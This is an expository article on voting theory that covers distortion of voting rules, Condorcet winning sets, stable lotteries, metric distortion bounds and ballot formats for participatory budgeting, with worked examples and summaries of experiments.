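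RoboVote offered two kinds of poll. In an *objective* poll, the question had a correct answer, such as which company would have the highest earnings next quarter, and the site treated the rankings as estimates that might contain errors. In a *subjective* poll, such as where to go for pizza, the aim was to please the group. Only subjective polls used implicit utilitarian voting. Rankings limit the possible utilities but don't show how strongly anyone feels, and the algorithm minimizes regret within those limits. Spice was therefore too generous in writing that it can discern some of the voters' hidden values by comparing their rankings.

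The site's message about its "error of 0.2" depends on the assumption that the rankings match the voters' values. The site's claim that "No other group of alternatives can give a better guarantee" is true because the rule minimizes regret on the voters' own ballots.

Users could easily misjudge the size of the error, though. With ten alternatives and uniformly random utilities, even a set containing everyone's favorite would be worth only about 0.29 on the site's scale, so an error of 0.2 would be about two thirds of that value. The message would be easier to interpret if it also gave the likely value of the best set.

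It is unclear whether RoboVote still works. Procaccia's home page now gives two examples of his websites: Spliddit, for dividing goods and rent, and Panelot, for selecting citizens' panels. He reports there that Spliddit stopped working in 2022 and that colleagues later revived it, but he reports nothing similar about RoboVote. *Ariel Procaccia*, a biography from Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, still credits him with founding RoboVote but doesn't say whether it still works.

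## Can a small set satisfy most voters, and does that help to pick one winner?

RoboVote chooses a committee by estimating how much utility the voters might lose. A simpler test is to count voters. A committee is a *Condorcet winning set* if, for every alternative outside it, fewer than half of the voters prefer that alternative to all the members. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011. If a winning set has only one member, that member is a *Condorcet winner*, an alternative that beats every other in a pairwise vote.

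In the earlier example with eleven voters, the pairwise majorities formed a cycle, so no single alternative passes the test, but every pair does. Seven voters prefer a to b, but only five prefer a to both b and c. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example with six voters and six alternatives. The first voter ranks them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the second ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and so on. Whichever alternative wins, five of the six voters prefer the same other alternative. Yet if 3 and 6 win together, at most two voters prefer any one of the other alternatives to both.

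### When two members are not enough

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine placed one cycle inside another to construct elections in which no pair is a winning set. Suppose 15 people choose bands for a festival from five rock, five jazz and five folk bands. Five people prefer rock to jazz to folk, five prefer jazz to folk to rock, and five prefer folk to rock to jazz. Within each group, the voters' rankings of the bands in each genre form a cycle, so for each band there is another of the same genre that four of the five voters prefer to it.

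If both chosen bands play jazz, the ten voters who prefer rock to jazz would rather have any rock band. If one plays rock and the other jazz, eight of those ten prefer some other rock band to both, which is also a majority. The same argument works for any two genres. One band from each genre would be a winning set, because only the five voters who like rock best could prefer an outside rock band to all three.

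So some elections need a committee of three. The smallest such election has six voters and six alternatives, and computer searches have not found one that needs a committee of four. Elkind and her coauthors showed that for m alternatives, about log₂ m members are always enough. Some alternative beats at least half of the others, so we can add it to the committee, remove everything it beats and repeat. For 1,000 alternatives, this gives a committee of at most ten.

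Later work on committee selection, in 2020, implied that a set of 32 alternatives always suffices, however many there are to choose from. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues reduced this to six, and Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, to five. According to *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond* (2026), it is still open whether the smallest size that always suffices is three, four or five.

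### Why five members always suffice

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2026) give a short version of the proof in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority*. The proof starts with a lottery over single alternatives. For each voter, we arrange the alternatives from worst to best along a line of length 1, giving each one a segment as long as its probability. An alternative's *rank* for that voter is the point where its segment begins, which equals the probability that she prefers it to a random draw from the lottery.

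The first step is to show that, for any cutoff t between 0 and 1, there is a lottery under which no alternative has a rank above t for more than a share 1 − t of the voters. In the six-voter cycle, equal probabilities work, since each alternative is first on one ballot, second on another, and so on. In general, a fixed-point theorem provides a lottery that gives positive probability only to the alternatives that rank above t for the most voters. Under any lottery, an alternative drawn from it ranks above t for a given voter with probability at most 1 − t. The alternatives in this lottery therefore rank above t for at most a share 1 − t of the voters on average. Since they all tie for the largest share, no alternative exceeds 1 − t.

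The second step is to draw k members from this lottery. A member *covers* a voter if every alternative the voter prefers to it has a rank above t. Each draw covers a given voter with probability at least 1 − t, so all k draws fail to cover her with probability at most t^k. The expected share of uncovered voters is therefore at most t^k, so some committee leaves at most that share uncovered.

Now take any outside alternative x. If a voter prefers x to the whole committee, then either the committee doesn't cover her or x has a rank above t for her. Adding the two shares gives at most

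1 − t + t^k.

For k = 5, the best cutoff is about 0.669. At most 33.1% of voters rank x above the cutoff and at most 13.4% are uncovered, so the total is at most 46.5%, which is less than half. For k = 4, the bound is 52.8%, so the proof fails.

| Members | At most this share prefers an outsider | No general guarantee can be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 40% |
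| 5 | 46.5% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 30.3% | 18.2% |

The last column is 2/(k + 1), which comes from larger versions of the festival example. *MILP the Gap* (2026) mentions a conjecture that this is the true value for every k, and proves that committees can reach it when k + 1 is at least eight ninths of the number of alternatives. For large k, a refinement of the proof lowers the guarantee to about 4.91/k by first choosing a few members and then choosing the rest for the voters still uncovered.

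The proof shows that a good committee exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. With 50 alternatives, a computer could check all 2.1 million committees of five.

Song and her coauthors also question using this test for large committees. If a conference accepts 20 papers, the fact that most reviewers prefer their favorite accepted paper to a rejected one is a weak reason for the rejection. They propose instead comparing an outsider, meaning an alternative not on the committee, with each voter's t-th favorite member. For t = 2, they prove that 19 members are always enough to ensure that no majority prefers an outsider, while some elections need at least five. As t grows, the number of members needed approaches 2t, so each voter's t-th favorite is roughly their median member.

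A winning set can also give voters very little total utility. In the earlier example with ten voters, d wins every pairwise vote, so d alone is a Condorcet winning set. But nobody ranks d first, so its distortion is unbounded. Counting voters does help to guarantee total utility if every alternative also has some chance of being chosen.

### Stable lotteries

Suppose n voters choose a committee of k members. It seems fair that a group of n/k voters should be able to fill one of the places. A committee is *stable* in this sense if, for every alternative x, fewer than n/k voters prefer x to every member. Stable committees don't always exist, but *stable lotteries* do. A stable lottery picks a committee of size k at random so that, for every x, the expected number of voters who prefer x to every member is less than n/k.

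Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues give a short proof that treats the problem as a game. A defender chooses a committee and an attacker chooses an alternative, and either may choose by lottery. The attacker scores a point for every voter who prefers that alternative to every member of the committee. By the minimax theorem, the lowest expected score the defender can guarantee is the same whether she moves first or second.

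So we can let the defender see the attacker's lottery before she chooses. She draws k alternatives independently from that lottery and fills any places left by duplicates with arbitrary alternatives. The attacker's alternative and the defender's k draws are k + 1 draws from the same lottery, so each is equally likely to be a given voter's favorite. The attacker therefore wins that voter with probability at most 1/(k + 1), which is less than 1/k. An algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the players' probabilities finds a stable lottery in reasonable time.

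### From a committee to one winner

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues use stable lotteries to choose a single winner. Half the time, their rule picks one of the m alternatives uniformly at random. Otherwise, it draws a committee of size √m from a stable lottery and picks one member at random.

With 100 alternatives, the committee has ten members. Let x be the best alternative and W its social welfare. For each voter, there are two cases:

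- If she doesn't prefer x to the whole committee, some member is worth at least as much to her as x.
- If she does, the committee may be worth nothing to her, but x is worth at most 1.

The total utility of all ten members, summed over all voters, is therefore at least W minus the number of voters who prefer x to the committee. That number is less than n/10 on average, so the expected total is at least W − n/10. The expected total utility of a randomly chosen member is a tenth of this, or at least W/10 − n/100.

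A uniformly random alternative is worth exactly n/100, since each voter's 100 utilities add up to 1. This makes up for what the committee might lose. Each part happens half the time, so the rule's expected social welfare is at least

1/2 × (W/10 − n/100) + 1/2 × n/100 = W/20.

The distortion is at most 20, compared with 45.6 for the harmonic rule. For any m, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2√m, which has the same order as the lower bound for all lotteries.

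The proof assumes only that each of a voter's utilities is at most 1 and that they add up to at least 1. The guarantee therefore also holds if each voter's favorite is worth exactly 1 to her, whatever the rest are worth, or if each alternative is worth either 0 or 1. As an example of the second case, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues describe a project leader who ranks budgets by how much money her project gets, although all that matters is whether it is enough to finish the project. The harmonic rule does noticeably worse when favorites are worth 1, with a distortion of slightly more than order m^(2/3).

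A fixed committee can replace the stable lottery. The bound from the five-member proof implies that there is always a committee of 20 such that at most 18.9% of voters prefer any given outsider to the committee. If the rule picks a random member of this committee half the time and a random one of the 100 alternatives the other half, the same calculation gives a distortion of at most 40. This is twice the bound for the stable lottery, but still better than the harmonic rule's.

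### When rankings reflect distances

The distortion of order √m depends on limiting each voter's utilities. The metric model needs no such limit. It measures how bad an alternative is for a voter by her distance from it, which may be physical, as for the site of a library, or represent political disagreement. The rule uses only the voters' rankings, in which each voter places closer alternatives higher. *Metric distortion* is the worst-case ratio between the total distance to the chosen alternative and the total distance to the best one.

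This ratio stays small because of the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If two people both live near a site, they also live near each other, so one person's ranking gives some information about the other's distances.

Suppose two voters must choose between library sites a and b, which are 4 km apart. Voter 1 prefers a and voter 2 prefers b. These ballots are consistent with both of the following cases, since a voter who lives halfway between the sites may rank either one first.

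| Where the voters live | Total distance to a | Total distance to b |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 at a, voter 2 halfway | 2 km | 6 km |
| Voter 1 halfway, voter 2 at b | 6 km | 2 km |

Whichever site a deterministic rule picks, its total distance might be three times that of the other site. A coin toss gives an expected total of 4 km in both cases, which is twice the minimum. So no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, and no lottery can guarantee one below 2.

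With unit-sum utilities, the best deterministic guarantee gets worse as the number of alternatives grows, but in the metric model it remains 3. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved this in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). Their rule looks for an alternative x for which we can give every voter v a different partner u, such that v likes x at least as much as u's favorite. If o is the best alternative, then v can reach u's favorite by going first to o and then to u. The favorite is no farther from u than o is. Therefore

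distance from v to x ≤ distance from v to o + 2 × distance from u to o.

Adding this up over all voters shows that the total distance to x is at most three times the total distance to o. Such an x always exists, and for the eleven voters it is a. The four voters who rank a last need partners whose favorite is a, and there are five of those. The two who rank c first can be paired with the fifth of these voters and one whose favorite is b.

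### Winning sets under distances

A Condorcet winner also has a metric distortion of at most 3, and Peters (2026), in *Two Observations on Metric Distortion and Condorcet Winning Sets*, extends this to committees. Let C be the average distance from the voters to some outside alternative x, and let q be the share of voters who prefer some member of the committee to x. For each of these voters, we can travel from x to the voter and on to that member, and the second leg is no longer than the first. So some member is within twice her distance to x, and averaging over these voters puts a member within 2C/q of x. The other voters can reach the committee by way of x. The average distance to the closest member is therefore at most

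C + (1 − q) × 2C/q = C × (2/q − 1).

If q is one half, this is 3C. For the five-member committee, q is at least 0.535, which gives about 2.74C. This compares the closest of five alternatives with the best single alternative, so the four extra places bring a modest gain.

Peters's second result is more useful for choosing one winner. If a lottery has a distortion clearly below 3, the alternatives it might select form a committee, and there is no outside alternative that nearly all voters prefer to that committee. Any lottery that beats the best deterministic rule therefore also gives a reasonably representative committee.

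### How lotteries came close to the limit

The simplest lottery, which picks a random voter's first choice, has a metric distortion of just under 3. Researchers conjectured that the best lottery would reach 2, but in 2022 Charikar and Ramakrishnan proved that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1126.

Getting below 3 was difficult because no rule that uses only pairwise votes can do it, and neither can any rule that always selects some voter's first choice. In 2024, Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu reached 2.753 by mixing a rule based on pairwise votes with one that draws a random voter.

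Their first ingredient was the *maximal lottery*, which no other lottery beats in expected majority margin. For the eleven voters, it selects alternative a with probability 7/11, b with 1/11 and c with 3/11. If we compare a draw from this lottery with any fixed alternative, a random voter is equally likely to prefer either one.

Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, lowered the bound to 2.5 in August, and Qilin Ye independently found the same result. Their rule uses a maximal lottery half the time and a new lottery, which Frank calls Integrated Veto, the other half. In Integrated Veto, each alternative starts with a score equal to its share of first-place votes. All voters then steadily reduce the score of their least favorite alternative among those with scores above zero, until every score is zero. An alternative's probability is proportional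 to its average score during this process.

Each half has a distortion of 3 alone, but their worst cases differ. Frank also shows that the mixture's distortion is at least 2.5. In one example, many voters have many different favorites, and an alternative a is at distance 1 from everyone. Each voter is at distance 1 from their own favorite and 3 from all the other favorites. Another alternative, b, narrowly beats a in a pairwise vote, and is at distance 1 from the voters who prefer it to a and 3 from the rest. Integrated Veto picks one of the favorites, at an average distance of almost 3, and the maximal lottery picks b, at an average of about 2. The mixture's average distance is therefore about 2.5, compared with 1 for a.

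Stable lotteries improved the result again, this time without mixing two rules. A *stable k-lottery* is a lottery over alternatives such that, if we draw from it k times independently, a random voter prefers any given alternative to all k draws with probability at most 1/(k + 1). To choose a single winner, we draw only once. With k = 1 this is a maximal lottery, and as k grows it approaches picking a random voter's first choice. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) prove in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* that k = 2 already gives a distortion of 7/3.

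| Lottery for the eleven voters | a | b | c | Guarantee for any profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random voter's first choice | 45% | 36% | 18% | 3 |
| Maximal lottery | 64% | 9% | 27% | 3 |
| Integrated Veto | 53% | 39% | 7% | 3 |
| Equal mixture of the last two | 58% | 24% | 17% | 2.5 |
| Stable 2-lottery | 61% | 21% | 18% | 2.33 |

Computing a stable 2-lottery requires knowing only how often each alternative is the favorite among any three. This is useful when people compare a few options at a time and never produce a full ranking. No other rule that uses only this information has a better guarantee.

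### Random-size stable lotteries

With k = 1, the lottery responds to alternatives that many voters place moderately high, while with a large k it responds mainly to alternatives that some voters prefer to almost everything else. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) combines the two by making the number of draws, D, random. Its *random-size stable lottery* ensures that a random voter prefers any given alternative to all D draws with probability at most the average of 1/(D + 1). The rule must fix one lottery before D is known. Computing a separate stable lottery for each size and mixing them would not generally give this guarantee.

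Shah's best version makes 1, 2, 9 or 10 draws, choosing the number with fixed probabilities, and has a distortion of at most 2.1441. He also proves that no random-size stable lottery with a fixed distribution of draws can guarantee a distortion below 2.136.

The proof can't directly bound the extra distance for each voter separately, because a voter may be right next to the best alternative and far from most of the others. Shah therefore adds a correction to each voter's loss, which depends on how often the more distant alternatives win from her point of view. Each corrected loss has a suitable bound. Stability ensures that the corrections cancel out over all voters, so averaging these bounds gives the result.

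Shah reports that he obtained all the proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, under his significant guidance, and that he verified them himself. Cai, Frank and colleagues also credit the main ideas of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. They allowed any increasing function, instead of a random number of draws, to set how much weight the lottery gives to different parts of a voter's ranking. This reduced the distortion to 2.1248 in September 2026.

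| Year | Lottery | Metric distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Maximal lottery mixed with a random voter's choice | 2.753 |
| 2026 | Maximal lottery mixed with Integrated Veto | 2.5 |
| 2026 | Random-size stable lottery | 2.1441 |
| 2026 | Stable lottery with a general weight function | 2.1248 |
| – | No lottery can guarantee less than | 2.1126 |

No weight function can bring the distortion below 2.1232, so closing the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds would take a different kind of rule or a stronger lower bound. The gap hardly matters in practice.

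Charikar, Lassota and colleagues introduced the weight functions in research on Condorcet winning sets, to prove that six members suffice. The lottery in the five-member proof is the special case in which all the weight lies above the cutoff t. So the search for small representative committees did help to pick one winner in both models, by contributing the lottery used to prove that such committees exist.

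### Choosing between only two alternatives

These lotteries may give many alternatives a chance of winning. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) proves that for every profile there is a lottery over just two alternatives with a distortion below 3. The general improvement is far too small to matter in practice, but it becomes substantial when one alternative is popular. If half of the voters rank it first, the distortion is at most 7/3. In the election with eleven voters, where a has five first places, the paper's formula picks a with probability 60% and b with probability 40%, for a distortion of at most 2.45.

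No lottery over two alternatives can guarantee less than 7/3 in general. In large versions of the festival example, almost two thirds of voters prefer some outsider to both bands in the lottery. Suppose the outsider is at distance 1 from every voter, and each other band is at distance 1 from the voters who prefer it to the outsider and 3 from the rest. These voters are then at distance 3 from whichever band wins, so the average distance is at least about 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 1 = 7/3.

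### Committees under distances

The constant-factor guarantees for one winner no longer hold when a committee is compared with the best committee of the same size. Suppose voters live at four possible clinic sites, two in an eastern town and two in a western town far away. There is money for three clinics, and each voter cares only about the closest one. Every voter ranks her own site first and the other site in her town second. The ballots don't show whether the two sites in either town are across the street from each other or 5 km apart.

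Any choice leaves out one site. If that site is in the east, the eastern sites may be 5 km apart while the western ones are almost in the same place. The best committee would then use both eastern sites and one western site, for a total distance of almost zero, so the distortion is unbounded. A lottery doesn't help, because for at least one of the towns it leaves out a site at least half the time. *Constant-Factor Distortion Mechanisms for k-Committee Election* (Pulyassary and Swamy, 2025) reports that no rule that uses only rankings has bounded distortion for committees of more than two members. With two members, the distortion can grow in proportion to the number of voters.

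The result depends on counting only the closest member. Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris (2022) studied a more general cost, the distance to a voter's q-th closest member. If q is more than half of k, drawing a random voter and selecting her top k alternatives gives a distortion of at most 3. To prove this, let C(v) be voter v's cost under the best committee. More than half of that committee's members are within C(v) of her. The same is true for any other voter u, so at least one member is close to both, and the two voters are at most C(v) + C(u) apart. If the lottery draws u, at least q of her top k alternatives are within C(u) of her, so v's cost is at most C(v) + 2C(u). Averaging over both v and u gives the bound of 3. In the clinic example with q = 2, each voter needs two clinics nearby, and no committee of three can provide that in both towns.

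Pulyassary and Swamy show that when only the closest member counts, asking voters for a small number of distances is enough to restore a constant distortion. In the clinic example, one eastern voter and one western voter could each say how far it is to the other site in their town. Pulyassary and Swamy focus on the case where the voters themselves are the alternatives, and their methods succeed with a constant probability, which repetition can increase.

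One of their methods uses the fact that a ranking already sorts the alternatives by distance. About ten questions are enough to find out how many of 1,000 alternatives lie within 5 km of a voter. The first is about the alternative in the middle of her ranking, the next is about the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Repeating this for a range of distances produces an approximate map, on which a standard algorithm can choose the committee. Pulyassary and Swamy first reduce the problem to a small number of representative points, which limits the number of questions per voter to order log k × log n. Another method chooses members one at a time and favors places far from those already chosen. Its total number of questions grows so slowly with the number of voters that, in a large election, most voters don't have to answer any.

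## How much do ballots that show strength of preference help?

We can use distortion to compare types of ballot as well as voting rules. For each type of ballot, we look for the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee. The lower this distortion, the more useful the ballot is for finding the outcome with the greatest total utility.

Asking each voter one yes-or-no question can greatly reduce distortion. In the earlier example with two voters, one prefers a and the other prefers b, and any fixed choice has a distortion of 3. Suppose we ask each voter whether her favorite is worth at least 0.75 to her. If only one says yes, her favorite has the higher total utility, and choosing it gives a distortion of 1. If they give the same answer, their utilities for their favorites differ by at most 0.25. At worst, the two alternatives then have total utilities of 1.25 and 0.75, so the distortion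 is at most 1.67.

### Ranking only the first few

Even ranking is a lot of work when there are many alternatives, so Borodin and colleagues studied ballots on which each voter ranks only her top t. They found that the best lottery for choosing a single winner from m alternatives has a distortion of order √m or m/t, whichever is larger. Ranking more than about √m alternatives therefore improves the guarantee by at most a constant factor. With 100 alternatives, the bound for their rule is 40 whether voters rank ten or all 100.

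The rule fills in the rest of each ballot in an arbitrary order and then treats the ballot as complete. This does limited harm, because an alternative outside a voter's top ten is worth less than 0.1 to her.

Ballots that name only a favorite give too little information to guarantee low distortion. Suppose there are n voters and 100 alternatives, and each alternative is the favorite of 1% of the voters. Any lottery must give some alternative x a chance of at most 1%. It is possible that the voters who named x value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while all the others value x and their own favorite at 1/2 each. Then the total value of x is about n/2 and that of every other alternative is n/200, so the lottery's distortion is at least about 50. Choosing uniformly at random, without using the ballots, already guarantees a distortion of at most 100.

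For deterministic rules, complete rankings don't improve on the order m² that first choices guarantee. The lower part of a ranking mostly orders alternatives that the voter may value at almost nothing, so knowing where her utilities become small is more useful.

### Sorting alternatives into bands

A *threshold approval* ballot records strength of preference directly. The designer announces t thresholds, the same for everyone, and each voter sorts the alternatives into t + 1 bands. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, for example, the top band holds everything worth at least 0.1 to her, the middle band holds everything from 0.01 up to 0.1, and the bottom band holds the rest. She doesn't rank the alternatives within a band.

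In the earlier example with ten voters and four alternatives, everyone ranked d second, and the rankings couldn't show whether the voters got any utility from d. A single threshold of 1/8 distinguishes the two extreme cases. Nobody places d above the threshold if the voters care only about their favorites, but all ten do if they divide their utility equally between their top two.

The deterministic rule of Latifian and colleagues gives each alternative a credit equal to the lowest utility in its band, or 0 in the bottom band, and then chooses the committee with the highest total credit. The thresholds are 1/δ, 1/δ², down to 1/δ^t = 1/(2m), so δ = (2m)^(1/t).

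To find the distortion, let W be the social welfare of the best committee, and suppose that only a voter's favorite member counts. The credits can understate W in two ways:

- If a voter's favorite member is above the last threshold, its credit is at least 1/δ of its utility, because each band covers a factor of δ.
- If it is below the last threshold, the credit is 0, but the voter's loss is less than 1/(2m). Over all n voters, this loss is at most n/(2m). The best committee is worth at least n/m, since even an average alternative is worth that much, so the loss is at most W/2.

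The best committee's total credit is therefore at least (W − W/2)/δ = W/(2δ). The chosen committee has at least as much credit, and its true welfare is no lower than its credit. The distortion is therefore at most

2δ = 2(2m)^(1/t).

Under additive utility, the second loss can be k times as large, but the best committee is also worth at least k times as much. The same bound holds for all the norms described earlier.

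A lottery does better with the same number of thresholds. Half the time, it chooses a committee uniformly at random, and otherwise it uses the credits. The random committee makes up for small utilities, so the last threshold can be higher. With 100 alternatives, one winner and a single threshold of 0.1, the expected social welfare is at least

1/2 × (W − 0.1n)/10 + 1/2 × 0.01n = W/20.

For t thresholds, the lottery uses δ = m^(1/(t+1)), and the terms with n cancel in the same way. Half the time the lottery draws uniformly, which gives at least k/m of the maximum on average. The distortion is therefore at most the smaller of 2m^(1/(t+1)) and 2m/k.

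| Thresholds, for one winner among 100 | Deterministic rule, at most | Any deterministic rule, at least | Lottery, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 98 | 20 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 1 | 3.6 |

With complete rankings, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 2,451, while the stable-lottery rule guarantees 20. One threshold is enough to match that lottery bound, and two thresholds let a deterministic rule come close to it. About log₂ m thresholds keep the distortion below a constant for any number of alternatives m. The advantage disappears when there are few alternatives. With four, the one-threshold bound is 16, while choosing the plurality winner guarantees 13.

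The lower bounds arise because a threshold set too high or too low can lead to a bad choice. If there is one threshold and it is above 1/99, every voter could value 99 alternatives at 1/99 each and the last one at 0. All 100 alternatives then land in the bottom band, and the rule might choose the worthless one. If the threshold is 1/99 or lower, the top band includes everything from 1/99 to 1. When every voter places the same two alternatives there, the chosen one may be worth 1/99 to each voter and the other 98/99, a ratio of 98. With t thresholds, the bands must together cover this factor of 99, so at least one band covers a factor of 99^(1/t).

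For committees of any fixed size, the upper and lower bounds have the same order, which is m^(1/t) for deterministic rules and m^(1/(t+1)) for lotteries. Under best-representative utility, the lottery bound has the best possible order for every committee size. The deterministic bound does too if the committee leaves out a constant share of the alternatives. The best guarantees are unknown for larger committees under other definitions of utility. Finding the committee with the most credit can be computationally hard.

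### Voting on a city's budget

In participatory budgeting, projects have different costs, so a ballot can also require voters to consider costs. *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, by Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues, compared four types of ballot, assuming that each voter's utilities are additive and sum to 1. The table gives the order of the best possible distortion for each type with m projects.

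| Ballot | What the voter does | With a lottery | Deterministic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | picks her best set of projects within the budget | m | at least 2^m/√m |
| Ranking by value | ranks projects by utility | between √m and √m × log m | m² |
| Ranking by value for money | ranks projects by utility per dollar | between √m and √m × log m | unbounded |
| Threshold approval | approves projects above one threshold | at most log² m, if the threshold is random | at most m², with a threshold of 1/m |

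Knapsack ballots do badly because they don't show which of the chosen projects matter to the voter. If every project costs the whole budget, each voter can only name one favorite.

Ranking by value for money fails for a different reason. Suppose a city has $1 million, a bench costs $1,000 and a swimming pool costs the full million. Every voter ranks the bench first on value for money. The bench might be worth 1 to each of them and the pool nothing, so choosing the pool has unbounded distortion. But the bench might instead be worth 0.001 and the pool 0.999, and then choosing the bench gives voters only 1/999 of the value they would get from the pool. The cheaper the bench, the smaller this fraction can be.

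Threshold approval has the lowest distortion only if the city draws the threshold at random. With any fixed threshold, the important differences in utility can all lie above it or all lie below it, and even a lottery has a distortion of at least order √m. A random threshold has a reasonable chance of falling where those differences are.

For deterministic rules, distortion depends heavily on the exact threshold. It is unbounded when the threshold is above 1/(m − 1). Benadè and colleagues proved a bound of order m² for a threshold of 1/m. Latifian and colleagues later showed that when all projects cost the same, a threshold of 1/(2m) lowers the bound to order m.

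Benadè and colleagues also ran simulations with ballots from Boston's participatory budgeting in 2015 and 2016, when voters chose among ten projects. They drew small groups of five to ten voters, generated random utilities consistent with the real ballots, and worked out how these voters would fill in each type of ballot. Deterministic rules that minimize distortion lost only 2–3% of the possible welfare, and threshold approval lost the least. The worst results came from a method common in practice, in which each voter approves four projects and the city funds the most popular ones until the money runs out.

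These simulations favor threshold approval because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on a separate part of the data, and because their simulated voters never misjudged a utility.

### Asking for a few numbers

Voters can also rank the alternatives and answer a few questions about their utilities. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) considers two kinds of question. In a *value query*, a voter gives her utility for one alternative. In a *comparison query*, she says whether one alternative is at least, say, three times as good for her as another. With a limited number of these questions, deterministic rules can do much better than any rule that uses only rankings, including rules that use lotteries.

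Even one value query per voter helps. Suppose each voter names her favorite alternative and states its utility, and the alternative with the highest total of stated utilities wins. No alternative is worth more to a voter than her favorite, so the sum of all stated utilities is an upper limit on the best social welfare. With m alternatives, the winner receives at least 1/m of that sum, so the distortion is at most m. No deterministic rule can match this bound with rankings alone when there are 100 alternatives.

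Asking each voter more questions can reproduce a threshold ballot. If a voter has already ranked 100 alternatives, the halving method described earlier for distances takes seven questions to find where her utility falls below a given threshold. Seven thresholds take at most 49 questions and guarantee a distortion of 4.3. Asking for every utility would take only about twice as many questions, but the reduction grows with the number of alternatives, m. In 2021, Anshelevich and colleagues reported a conjecture that far fewer questions are enough, with a constant number per voter giving a distortion of order √m and about log m per voter giving a constant distortion.

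Voters can also indicate strength of preference without numbers. Kahng, Latifian and Shah, in *Voting with Intensive Preferences*, studied rankings on which voters mark where their preference is especially strong. For example, a voter can show that she likes *a* somewhat more than *b*, but *b* much more than *c*.

### Fewer bits than a ranking

Ballots that show strength of preference can be shorter than rankings. A ranking of 100 alternatives takes about 525 bits, since there are about 2^525 possible orders. Sorting the same alternatives into eight bands takes at most 300 bits, or three per alternative. A deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 4.3 using the bands, so many of the bits in a ranking record distinctions that hardly affect total utility.

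Mandal, Shah and Woodruff, in *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, determined how many bits each voter must send when the designer can ask any question, as long as everyone gets the same one. To guarantee distortion d when choosing one winner, each voter must send about m/d bits if the question is fixed and about m/d³ if it is chosen at random, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the allowed distortion therefore cuts the answer to about half its length for a fixed question and about an eighth for a random one.

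For a committee of k members under best-representative utility, both figures are k times smaller, unlike in the earlier result for rankings, where extra places didn't improve the best guarantee at first. With a fixed question, Mandal and colleagues group utilities into bands and ask voters about one band, chosen in advance or at random. If a voter has many alternatives in that band, a random committee probably includes one of them. If she has only a few, she can list them in a short message. A larger random committee is more likely to include one of a voter's alternatives, so voters can send shorter lists.

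These figures are most relevant for software. In the best method for one winner, each voter compresses all her utilities into a few random sums, which the designer then adds up over all voters. Computers can do this easily, but hardly anyone could in a voting booth. Programs can do even better if they don't all have to answer the same question. Each program could vote for a single alternative, chosen with a probability equal to that alternative's utility. With many programs, the vote counts come close to the total utilities, even though each vote takes only seven bits for 100 alternatives.

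### Can people fill in these ballots?

For threshold approval, Benadè and colleagues suggest asking voters, for example, to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the projects and to select those that would receive at least 100. The voter has to consider all the projects together, because if she would give 400 points to each of two projects, she can approve at most two others, even if there are ten that she likes. A voter who approves everything she likes is answering a different question, and her ballot gives her more influence than the unit-sum assumption allows.

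A weaker guarantee can still hold when voters make moderate errors. Suppose voters misjudge each utility by a factor of at most 2 in either direction, and the designer halves the last threshold to allow for this. The chosen committee may then get twice the credit it should and the best committee half, which multiplies the bound by four. The bands also become slightly wider, so for 100 alternatives and three thresholds, the distortion rises from 11.7 to at most 59. But if most voters mistakenly approve a project that is worth nothing to them, it can win, and the distortion is then infinite.

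Experiments with people have not confirmed the theoretical advantage of threshold approval. In *Efficiency and Usability of Participatory Budgeting Methods*, Benadè, Itzhak and colleagues asked more than 1,200 online participants which of ten items they would take to a desert island, given a weight limit. Some participants filled in one type of ballot, and others divided 100 points among the items. The researchers chose a set of items from one group's ballots and used another group's points to measure how much utility that set lost.

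| Ballot | Result for lost utility | Average time to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Approve up to five items | under 0.5% | 45 seconds |
| Ranking by value for money | under 0.5% | almost 3 minutes |
| Ranking by value | 8%, the largest loss | about 70 seconds |
| Dividing 100 points | used to measure the losses | 96 seconds |

Threshold approval ranked between the best and worst formats on lost utility. Approving five items was also the most accurate format. Over half of the participants who both voted this way and divided points gave consistent answers across the two. Yet participants felt that rankings expressed their preferences best and the two approval ballots worst.

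The task was unusually easy, however. Participants largely agreed on what they needed, and water alone received 29 of the 100 points on average. The seven items other than the pistol, sunglasses and top coat together fit within the weight limit and received 89 points. A city's residents are likely to disagree more. The rule minimized distortion for every type of ballot, so some of the loss from rankings may come from guarding against unlikely worst cases.

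*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) used a more realistic task. About 1,800 participants each received a location on the map of an imaginary city and voted on 10 or 20 projects taken from real elections. Approving a fixed number of projects was again the fastest format, and this time participants also rated it the most expressive. Threshold approval and dividing points took longer than every other format except ranking by value for money. The researchers suggest threshold approval was slow partly because it needs a scale shared by all voters and partly because it was unfamiliar.

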